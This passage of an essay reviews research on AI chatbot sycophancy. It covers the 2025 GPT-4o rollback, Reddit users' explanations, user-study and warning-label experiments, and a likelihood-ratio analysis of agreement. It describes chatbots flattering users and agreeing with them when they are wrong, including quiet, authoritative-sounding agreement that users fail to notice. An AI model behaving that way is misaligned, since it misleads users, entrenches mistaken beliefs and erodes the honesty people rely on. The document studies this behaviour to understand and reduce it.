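The second pair of correlations is partly built into the scale, because one obsequiousness statement, that the chatbot "prioritized getting in A's good graces" (A being the user), is itself a judgement about motive. The near-zero figures for agreement are more informative, because they show that readers could notice agreement without holding it against the chatbot. These readers were observers, who usually recognize flattery more easily than its target does, so users receiving the agreement themselves may be even less likely to object.

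Users may be less suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them without praising them. Of Sun and Wang's four chatbots, the neutral, adapting one scored highest on authenticity, though only slightly higher than the complimentary, balanced one. It avoided hedging, sounded authoritative and cited data, so a user could easily mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. The less humanlike sycophantic chatbot gained more trust than the humanlike one and was just as good at convincing people that they were right.

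This matters for how companies respond to complaints. Rehani and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew a model update because it was too sycophantic. To prevent such complaints, a developer can make a chatbot less gushing, less ready to agree when the user is wrong, or both. Changing only the tone would remove the sign that people notice most easily and leave the behaviour that misleads them. Approval training could unintentionally have the same result if the people rating the answers mark down flattery but not quiet agreement. Instead of calling a user's poor business plan brilliant, which might put her on her guard, the chatbot would then tell her that the available data supports it.

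## What users say about why chatbots agree with them

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Within three days the company saw that the update had gone wrong, and on 28 April it started restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

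OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some of its expert testers felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went with the users. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage. The good trial results are consistent with the complaints after the release, because such results are averages and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. An update that annoyed only 1% of them would have annoyed five million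 people.

People disagreed from the start about why GPT-4o flattered its users. On OpenAI's own forum, in a thread called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user dismissed the company's talk of improving the model's personality and wrote, "That's manipulation." In a comment that appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because he didn't think people understood all the ways it could go wrong. His concern doesn't imply manipulation, since a badly chosen reward can produce flattery that nobody intended.

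By March 2026, the Associated Press had reported on research into how chatbots' flattery leads to bad advice (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*).

### Searching Reddit for complaints and theories

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on why users think chatbots agree with them. It studies r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI doesn't run.

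Many people who complain about flattery have never heard the word "sycophancy", so the researchers needed other search terms. They extracted phrases from 21 research papers and kept the 73 that software rated as closest in meaning to "sycophancy". These included "flattery", "praise" and "compliments", but also "letter", "press" and "preprint". On 1 January 2026 they searched the forum for each term and kept posts from the previous six months. This gave them 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people.

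The researchers then read posts and comments closely to find out what people thought, setting aside the irrelevant ones and grouping the rest into themes. They estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it across the whole collection.

The percentages below are rough because they come from the word counts. A search for "letter" may well have brought in discussions of cover letters, which would make every theme look rarer than it was. The researchers also used a standard list of emotional words to separate positive from negative comments, but the list can't be used to tell whether a user is happy about the flattery or happy that it's gone.

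### Three explanations

Some users blamed training and saw sycophancy as a by-product rather than something the developers had chosen. The most detailed post from this group described approval training much as AI researchers do. In accommodation theory, such training counts as outside pressure, so people who believe this explanation should discount the chatbot's agreement without resenting it.

Only about 0.05% of the discussion, roughly 70 posts and comments, named this kind of training. More users probably had the idea, since someone could write that ChatGPT "learned to say what people like" without using the technical term. Noshin and colleagues give no percentages for the other explanations, so those explanations cannot be ranked.

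In a related theory, one user blamed the text that models learn from, arguing that people-pleasing is common in human writing because society values it, and that chatbots would change if society did. This explanation doesn't fit outside pressure or ingratiation very well. The chatbot would be more like someone who grew up in a very polite family and says nice things to everybody. In Jones and Wortman's scheme, that habit should barely affect how much people like him.

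Many other users thought that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared its agreeableness to the features that keep people on social media. In this explanation, the company is ingratiating itself with users through the chatbot. Users who believe this should think less of the company, and they may think less of the chatbot too if they don't separate the two.

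As evidence, one user pointed to GPT-4o's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. According to the post, the prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. That means mirroring the user's style, not endorsing their opinions. But the user may have been right that such instructions matter, because OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, before it restored the older model.

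The training and business theories are also compatible. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't intended the behaviour, which supports the users who called it a by-product. But the company had chosen to train on thumbs-up ratings, and it released the update because users in the trial liked it. Someone who knows this might excuse the chatbot and accept that the company didn't plan to flatter her, but still think the company cared too much about being liked.

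Some users blamed themselves or each other. One described the model as a mirror of the user's own views that becomes a yes-man when those views contradict each other. Another thought that everyone's conversations shape how ChatGPT talks to everyone else, and took some responsibility for the flattery, having enjoyed it. Both ideas have some support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately more often when they have a profile of the user, and thumbs-up ratings let users influence later versions. This explanation involves neither outside pressure nor ingratiation, and it excuses both the chatbot and the company.

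Accommodation theory predicts that people who suspect a business motive will react worse than people who blame training. The Reddit study can't test this, because the researchers report explanations and reactions separately. One post does connect the two. Its writer had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it, but lost all confidence and gave the project up after learning that the people-pleasing was deliberate. But the writer was mostly angry at having been foolish enough to believe the praise.

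### What users did about it

About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10% was positive about it or related behaviour. The half-point difference isn't meaningful given how the researchers counted, so the figures are best read as a sign that both reactions were common.

Distrust came up in about 1.3%, usually as a complaint about reliability. One user noted that ChatGPT said "you're correct" to every objection, even wrong ones, which made its judgement worthless. A person can reach this conclusion without attributing any motive to the chatbot.

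Attempts to get around the problem were more common, and about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions. Users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning or asked it what they were overlooking. One user recommended neutral questions, explaining that if you say you felt ill after eating a banana and ask whether bananas cause allergies, the answer will lean toward allergy. Asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead doesn't reveal what you want to hear.

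Another user had learned to skip the compliments and look for where the real answer began. This saves time, but it only filters out praise. If the chatbot has also agreed with a mistaken assumption in the question, the user will still read that agreement in the answer.

Some users moved to other chatbots, or kept ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it. One of these users called its behaviour "sycophantic manipulation" and described coming to accept it out of loneliness. The groups in the study overlapped. The same user tested ChatGPT with bad business ideas, reported that custom instructions had made it push back, and praised a competitor, Grok, for calling an offensive joke rude.

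Users who welcomed the behaviour often wrote about trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client whatever the client says. Another defended a woman who was going through a divorce and had received only flattery from ChatGPT, arguing that it had evidently helped her. To this user, the chatbot's motive hardly mattered if the result was good.

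Noshin and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to eliminate sycophancy entirely. The posts are good evidence that some people feel helped, but some of what they praise isn't sycophancy, if that means unwarranted agreement. A user who worked in mental health admired GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support takes courage, which is often true. It's unclear from the posts whether these users would have done as well with a chatbot that was equally kind but sometimes disagreed. Other users in the same forum described harm. One with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT kept supplying illness statistics on request, which made the anxiety worse.

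### Who posts about flattery

The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more at ease with technology than the public. The 54,014 people in the collection also equal only about 0.5% of the forum's membership, and they felt strongly enough about something to write a post or comment.

The researchers searched for words like "flattery", which is a more serious problem for judging awareness. People who had never noticed ChatGPT flattering them had no reason to use those words, so the study can show how people explain sycophancy once they have seen it, but not how many see it.

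Interviews by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, come a little closer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* explains that the company's interviewing tool asked people what they did and didn't want from AI, and that Claude then sorted the answers into categories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study* reports that 10.8% raised sycophancy. People could raise several concerns, so this wasn't necessarily anyone's main worry. The figure doesn't depend on a search for complaints, but it leaves out anyone who noticed the flattery and didn't mind.

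### Users who don't notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy while it is affecting their work. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs to fix, each with four planted errors. Each student used a different chatbot for each program. One was instructed to support whatever the student believed about the errors, and the other corrected mistaken beliefs. The students didn't know that the chatbots differed.

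Students who used the correcting chatbot closed about 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best score the researchers could achieve. Those who used the sycophantic one closed about 5%, which was not reliably more than zero.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, even though one had left most of them stuck and the other had helped. They did rate the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and they felt that their program had improved more with it. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference in the other ratings.

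When the researchers asked afterwards whether the chatbots had differed, seven students described something like sycophancy. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. Several attributed what had happened to their own behaviour. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because their questions hadn't been open enough. These students didn't think the chatbot had adapted to them at all, so they had no reason to suspect a motive and discount its answers.

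When the interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday life, twelve of the 24 students described them changing their answers to agree, but eight of those twelve had not noticed the sycophancy in the experiment. The student who blamed his or her own uninformed questions was one of the eight, and told the interviewers that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt".

These students had what Friestad and Wright call persuasion knowledge, but they didn't apply it to the conversation they were having. The interviewers' direct questions about overly agreeable chatbots may have prompted some of the memories, but the students could hardly have described the behaviour so specifically if it were new to them.

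Noticing the sycophancy didn't always help either. Two of the seven students who described it had relied too heavily on that chatbot's bad advice. Sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, even though they were no more likely to notice it. These patterns are tentative because there were so few students, but they suggest that how much sycophancy influences people doesn't always depend on whether they notice it.

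### Why readers notice more than users

People who read other people's conversations seem to have no such difficulty. In Rehani and colleagues' second study, readers gave strongly sycophantic chatbots an average of 4.09 out of 5 on the Social Sycophancy Scale and less sycophantic ones 2.70, a very large difference by the standards of psychology (d = 2.32). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a strongly sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. In the third study, which used different conversations, the figure was about 87%.

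The two sets of results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. Rehani and colleagues' readers had a questionnaire with statements such as "Showed excessive flattery", so they knew what to look for. Bo and colleagues' students were trying to fix a program, and nobody mentioned agreement until the end. One student said that a person absorbed in a problem just follows the same path and doesn't notice.

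The chatbots also differed. The sycophantic ones in the reading studies flattered users as well as agreeing with them, while the others were instructed to challenge users. Bo and colleagues varied only agreement. In their example, even the correcting chatbot calls a student's suggestion a great idea before correcting it, so tone would have given students little warning of sycophancy.

Expertise probably mattered as well. Anyone can notice a chatbot siding with a person in a quarrel, but only someone who recognizes a mistake about machine learning can notice a chatbot endorsing it. One student said that wrong information is easy to identify only if you know the field. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT flattering them had often tested it by giving it ideas they knew to be bad, asking the same question in different ways, or comparing its answer with another chatbot's. The students, by contrast,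 had 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot and were working on problems they didn't fully understand.

The students were also the targets of any sycophancy, while the readers were only observers. Rehani and colleagues suggest that this matters for sycophancy as it does for flattery, but comparing the two studies can't confirm it because so much else differed. It would help to have other novices read the students' conversations and to have both groups fill in the same scale. If these new readers still saw much more sycophancy than the students did, the most likely reason would be that the students were the targets.

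The readers' high scores also don't show what motive they saw. Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may think of self-interest when a human flatters someone but not when a chatbot does. If so, a reader could easily recognise a chatbot's flattery without imposing an ingratiation penalty.

### How many people know about approval training

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022 (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The figure had already reached 47% in 2025. But people can hear a lot of news about AI, such as its effect on jobs, without learning how developers train chatbots.

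Many people misunderstand how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works* (2026) discusses a survey of Americans in which only 28% knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a prewritten script.

These beliefs should affect how people interpret agreement. A user who thinks the chatbot looked up the answer will take its agreement as confirmation from an independent source, and will see no motive that would be a reason to discount it. A user who thinks the chatbot follows a script might well suspect the company that wrote it. Even the 28% who chose the right answer may not know about approval training, since that answer mentions learned patterns but not human ratings.

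Neither survey measures how many people know that developers train chatbots on human approval, so neither can show whether the number is rising. Noshin and colleagues describe growing awareness of ChatGPT's sycophancy, but they collected six months of posts by searching for the subject, and people may post more about flattery because a new model flatters them more. Awareness of approval training has probably grown since OpenAI publicly connected thumbs-up ratings with sycophancy in 2025. To measure that growth, surveyors would have to ask people the same question about training every year without giving away the answer.

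## Telling users that a chatbot tends to agree

If most users don't notice when a chatbot flatters them, the simplest remedy is to tell them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues suggested that people might stop preferring sycophantic chatbots once the sycophancy was visible to them, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Several of the same researchers have since tested this with warning labels. They measured how much the chatbot influenced users as well as how users rated it, because people can distrust a chatbot and still act on what it says.

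### How users respond without a warning

The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight turns. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

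People who talked with the approving chatbot came away about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. They also rated the chatbot higher on performance trust (whether it seems capable and dependable) and moral trust (whether it seems truthful, genuine and well-meaning). The published confidence intervals imply that the effect on feeling in the right was about 0.6 standard deviations, and that the effects on willingness to repair the conflict and on moral trust were each a little over 0.25 standard deviations.

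These figures come from comparing an approving chatbot with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person any more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that a sycophantic chatbot may change people's minds less than the *Science* figures imply.

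In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The first put accuracy ahead of agreement and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The second was gently supportive, and the third agreed with users even at the expense of the facts. The fourth was an ordinary chatbot, included for comparison, with no instructions about accuracy or agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still finished with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version, 45% for the gently supportive one and 9% for the fully sycophantic one.

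Two hundred people then each discussed three policy proposals, including a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the fully sycophantic one 4.47. The accuracy-first version also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default.

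Users neither rewarded nor penalised extra sycophancy, even in a version that almost always gave way on facts. The default version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would score 50%. Its ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed a modest gain or penalty.

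The low ratings for the accuracy-first version are harder to interpret because, as Naveed and Fain point out, the personas differed in tone as well as in agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot the same instructions about tone and had 500 people try them. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. People therefore seem to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them even when it isn't told to be warmer.

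Naveed and Fain also measured influence and found that participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. But people lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. The overall difference between personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple outcomes (p = .056). If the difference is real, an agreeable chatbot influences people partly by leaving their confidence intact when a franker one would have lowered it. Users could hardly notice this influence, because their confidence would stay the same.

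### Four banners above the same chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reused the approving chatbot, the kinds of conflict and the eight-turn format from the *Science* experiment. All 2,610 participants talked with that chatbot, and the four groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the conversation.

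One group saw no banner, and another saw the basic banner, which read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact banner included the same warning and added that this behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, which isn't surprising because participants presumably knew they were talking to a machine. The result is still useful because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, recent legislative proposals have concentrated on this kind of disclosure.

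Both banners that described sycophancy lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner. Performance trust and perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either banner. People's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again fell by 0.15 with the sycophancy banner and 0.11 with the impact banner. The impact banner also lowered the perceived quality of the replies by 0.14.

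These changes are small. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person who saw the sycophancy banner would trust the chatbot's morals less than a random person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. But sycophancy hadn't raised moral trust by much in the *Science* experiment either, and a drop of 0.18 would cancel about two-thirds of that gain.

Moral trust includes ratings of whether the chatbot is genuine and has goodwill, qualities that listeners doubt in someone who is ingratiating. It fell slightly more than performance trust, as we would expect if the warning made people suspect the chatbot of trying to please them, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the results for the impact banner may also be weaker than they look. With about 650 people in each group, an effect of 0.11 should give a p value of about .05, but the reported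 values are close to .01.

Neither banner changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared about them, though they thought it was slightly less honest.

The figures below are the banners' effects on influence, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals. A banner that protected people would lower the first figure and raise the second.

| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
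|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence.

### How firmly the experiment rules out protection

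Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if its confidence interval excluded protective effects of 0.15 or more.

Only two of the six results clearly meet that standard, and both concern repair, under the basic and impact banners. The basic banner's result for feeling in the right is borderline, with an interval that ends at 0.15 after rounding. The intervals for the remaining three reach 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so a small protective effect remains possible. In an experiment of this size, a banner with no effect would meet the standard only about three times in four, so missing it isn't evidence that a banner works. The paper's title is stronger than its results justify, but the abstract's statement that the label "does not reliably reduce" influence fits them well.

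Combining the two groups who read about sycophancy gives a slightly clearer picture, though the researchers didn't plan this comparison. By a rough calculation, a warning lowered people's sense of being in the right by about 0.09 (interval −0.18 to 0.01) and raised their willingness to repair by about 0.03 (interval −0.07 to 0.12). Warned users may therefore have been a little less sure they were right, but there is hardly any sign that they were more willing to apologise.

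How much that matters depends on how much the chatbot influenced people. The approving chatbot in the *Science* study left people about 0.6 standard deviations surer than the critical one did, so a banner effect of 0.20 would undo about a third of the difference. For repair, the effect of sycophancy was only about 0.26. A banner effect of 0.15 would undo more than half of that, so 0.15 is a rather high threshold for "too small to matter".

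It is also possible that influence fell in step with trust, but the banners reduced trust too little for the experiment to detect the fall in influence. Suppose that each standard deviation of lost trust makes people half a standard deviation less sure that they were right. A banner that lowers trust by 0.18 would then lower their certainty by 0.09, which is about what happened. An experiment this size would find an effect of 0.09 significant only a little more than a third of the time.

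To separate the two, researchers need something that lowers trust much further, and one of the *Science* experiments comes closer to this. Cheng and colleagues had 801 people imagine themselves in a conflict and read a reply. They told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had, although AI had produced all the replies. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI rated its quality lower, and their moral trust was 1.09 points lower on a scale from 0 to 7, probably more than half a standard deviation. But the label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly weaken the effect of sycophancy on either.

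This is better evidence than the banners provide that ratings can change without influence changing, because the ratings moved so much more. But sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by about 1.5 points in that experiment, and a half-point change in that effect could easily have gone undetected. Learning that an adviser is a machine is also different from learning that it agrees with everybody.

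The banner experiment also had no comparison group that talked with a non-sycophantic chatbot, and participants judged their own behaviour only after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore can't tell how far the chatbot had swayed them. If a neutral chatbot would have left them just as sure of themselves, as the study of blame hints, then the banners had little influence to remove, and their failure to remove it is weak evidence about whether warnings work.

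A version with both kinds of chatbot, each with and without a banner, would solve this:

protection = (sycophantic − neutral, without a banner) − (sycophantic − neutral, with a banner)

Suppose people rate themselves 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 after the neutral one. The sycophancy has raised their rating by 0.4 points. If the ratings with a warning banner are 5.0 and 4.8, the banner has halved that effect. If they are 5.0 and 4.6, the gap is still 0.4 points, so the banner has made people warier of both chatbots without helping them tell good advice from flattery.

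If a warning led users to ignore everything a sycophantic chatbot told them, they would lose some useful information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who consulted an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot made less polarised choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarisation.

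### Warnings in political conversations

Political conversations with a flattering chatbot can also make people's attitudes more extreme and make them overconfident. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels didn't reduce sycophantic AI's capacity to make people overconfident in political discussions.

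Marvel and Ju's finding makes it less likely that the banners failed only because people were defending their own conduct, since people discussing a policy have no conduct of their own to defend. But people can be just as attached to their political views as to their side of an argument.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with the user. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss housing policy or another political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some of them read that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The attitudes of people who read this warning changed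 about 48% less. Their trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which wasn't significant.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found something similar among 2,144 people who talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Because ChatGPT was correcting a misconception, the warning reduced its influence when that influence was useful.

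Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in AI generally, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used. Orchinik and Rand's finding of less influence and unchanged trust therefore doesn't necessarily reverse the pattern from the banners. A person may decide that a chatbot is pushing an agenda and still think well of AI in general, so the finding doesn't show that a chatbot can lose influence while people's opinion of it stays the same.

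The effects on influence are also closer than "half" and "none" suggest. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced attitude change by about two points on a 100-point scale. If answers in the banner experiment were as spread out as those in *Science*, the sycophancy banner lowered people's sense of being in the right by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, which is also about two points out of 100. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect partly because they measured attitudes both before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. The experiments don't contradict each other, but the questions were different and the banner's true effect may be zero, so the similar estimates don't show that the two warnings worked equally well.

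There is still good reason to expect warnings to work less well against agreement. Someone whose chatbot contradicts her often wants an excuse to dismiss it, and a warning gives her one, but if the chatbot agrees with her, heeding the warning means questioning support for her own opinion. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot always argued against people who leaned clearly to one side, and it argued in a random direction only with those near the middle of the scale. Adding a chatbot that argued for the user's existing view would test whether the same warning protects people from both kinds of chatbot.

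### Why a warned user may still be swayed

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy works through feelings, such as feeling understood. Ratings for feeling understood did not change, which fits this explanation. The idea also resembles Chan and Sengupta's finding that people hold two attitudes toward an insincere flatterer.

Research by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gives this explanation some support. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Compared with users of a neutral chatbot, users of a sycophantic one became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. A statistical analysis linked that shift to feeling understood, but not to feeling more certain. However, this explains why people return to a sycophantic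 chatbot, and returning is one of the things the banners did reduce. Nobody has yet shown that feeling understood is what makes people surer they were right.

The comparison with flattery is also inexact. Chan and Sengupta's readers corrected for the flattery almost completely while its motive was fresh in their minds. Participants in the banner experiment could see the warning throughout the chat and had no reported time pressure, so their correction should have been near its strongest. Perhaps the results differ because it is easier to discount a store's sincerity than to revise a judgement about yourself, especially one you already held.

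Users may also have thought the warning applied to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The banner's wording, that the chatbot may agree with you "even when you are wrong", makes this easy because people who have just described a quarrel from their own side will often think they were right. They can think less of the chatbot and still accept its verdict on their quarrel.

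If so, a more specific warning might help. Orchinik and Rand tested one by telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning, perhaps because the chatbot's arguments soon make its side obvious. When a user describes a quarrel, a warning could instead show how the chatbot treats the other person. Naveed and Fain gave each of their personas 1,591 pairs of accounts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The fully sycophantic version cleared both people of blame in 63% of pairs, and even the default did so in 25%. A user who learns that the chatbot would probably have backed the other person too can't dismiss the warning just because she thinks she was right.

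Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may give users a false sense that they understand the system, which other research has linked to heavier reliance on AI. This is harder to reconcile with their results, because warned users reported less trust and less desire to return. It could still be true of users who think they have allowed for the bias and so trust the rest of what the chatbot says. To test this, the researchers would need to ask people how well they think they have corrected for the bias.

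A simpler possibility is that users can't correct for information the chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the banner experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it, so many users may never have discussed an apology. A banner warning that the chatbot may be taking the user's side doesn't supply the case for the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot's replies, for instance by including several perspectives or asking questions that help users think the situation through. If missing information is the main problem, those changes should help much more than a better banner.

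### Warnings that give a reason

The sycophancy banner described what the chatbot might do but not why. Some users may have settled on one of the explanations that Reddit users gave, and others may have seen no motive at all, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask. The fall in moral trust could therefore be an average of people who merely gave the chatbot less credit and people who thought worse of it for agreeing. The experiment doesn't test what happens when users attribute agreement to approval training.

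Testing that would take at least three warnings about the same chatbot. One would describe only the behaviour, another would add that the chatbot learned it from people's ratings, and a third would add that the company profits when users feel good and come back. Accommodation theory predicts that the third would lower trust more than the second. That drop might be larger for the company than for the chatbot, so the questionnaire would have to measure trust in both.

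The reason given for the chatbot's agreement might matter less for its influence on users than for how they rate it, since either reason makes the agreement poor evidence that the user was right. The two warnings could then produce quite different ratings but leave people equally sure of themselves.

Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives, and it reduced the chatbot's influence. But it also said that answers may be inaccurate, biased or selective, and either part could have caused the reduction. Participants might have resisted just as well after reading only that the chatbot would leave things out.

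## What a rational user should infer from agreement

A user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with people still has to decide how strongly its agreement supports a claim. She can work this out if she knows how often it agrees with correct claims and how often with incorrect ones.

As an illustration, suppose an honest adviser agrees with a correct claim 90% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time. A sycophantic adviser does the same, except that with probability s it agrees regardless of the facts. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the adviser is to agree when the claim is right than when it is wrong:

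likelihood ratio of agreement = (s + 0.9(1 − s)) ÷ (s + 0.3(1 − s))

The user multiplies her odds of being right by this ratio. If she starts at 50%, her belief should change as follows:

| s | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 52% | 12.5% |

She would need about three advisers with an s of 0.5, each judging independently, to support her as strongly as one honest adviser would. With an s of 0.9, she would need about eighteen. Asking the same chatbot three times doesn't count as asking three advisers, because whatever made it agree the first time will probably make it agree again.

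Sycophancy makes an adviser's disagreement less frequent but no less informative. The sycophantic adviser disagrees only when it is answering honestly, and then it disagrees with 10% of correct claims and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1 to 7 for any s below 1.

The ratio for agreement never falls below 1, so a user who finds flattery irritating would be mistaken to infer that she is wrong because the chatbot agreed with her. A flatterer's agreement should leave her about as confident as she was before.

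To tell whether a chatbot has disagreed with her, a rational user has to consider what she hoped to hear as well as what she said. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they think they did something wrong. If the chatbot replies that they did nothing wrong, it contradicts them but probably tells them what they want to hear. A rational user would discount that reply just as she would discount agreement.

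Disagreement would also be weaker evidence if advisers used it for show. Economists have studied advisers who mainly want to seem well informed and may therefore pander to the listener's existing beliefs. In one version of the model in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a quack who wants to pass for an expert can do the opposite and "anti-pander". If a chatbot contradicted users at random in a fifth of its replies and was honest in the rest, its disagreement would lower the user's belief from 50% to only 27%.

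### Agreement as a sign of goodwill

The adviser's reason for agreeing doesn't affect these figures, but it matters when the user wants to know whether the adviser wishes her well. Outside pressure, such as an employer's order that everyone speak English, weakens agreement as a sign of goodwill but doesn't make it evidence against goodwill. An ingratiation penalty is rational only if self-seeking people agree more often than friendly ones.

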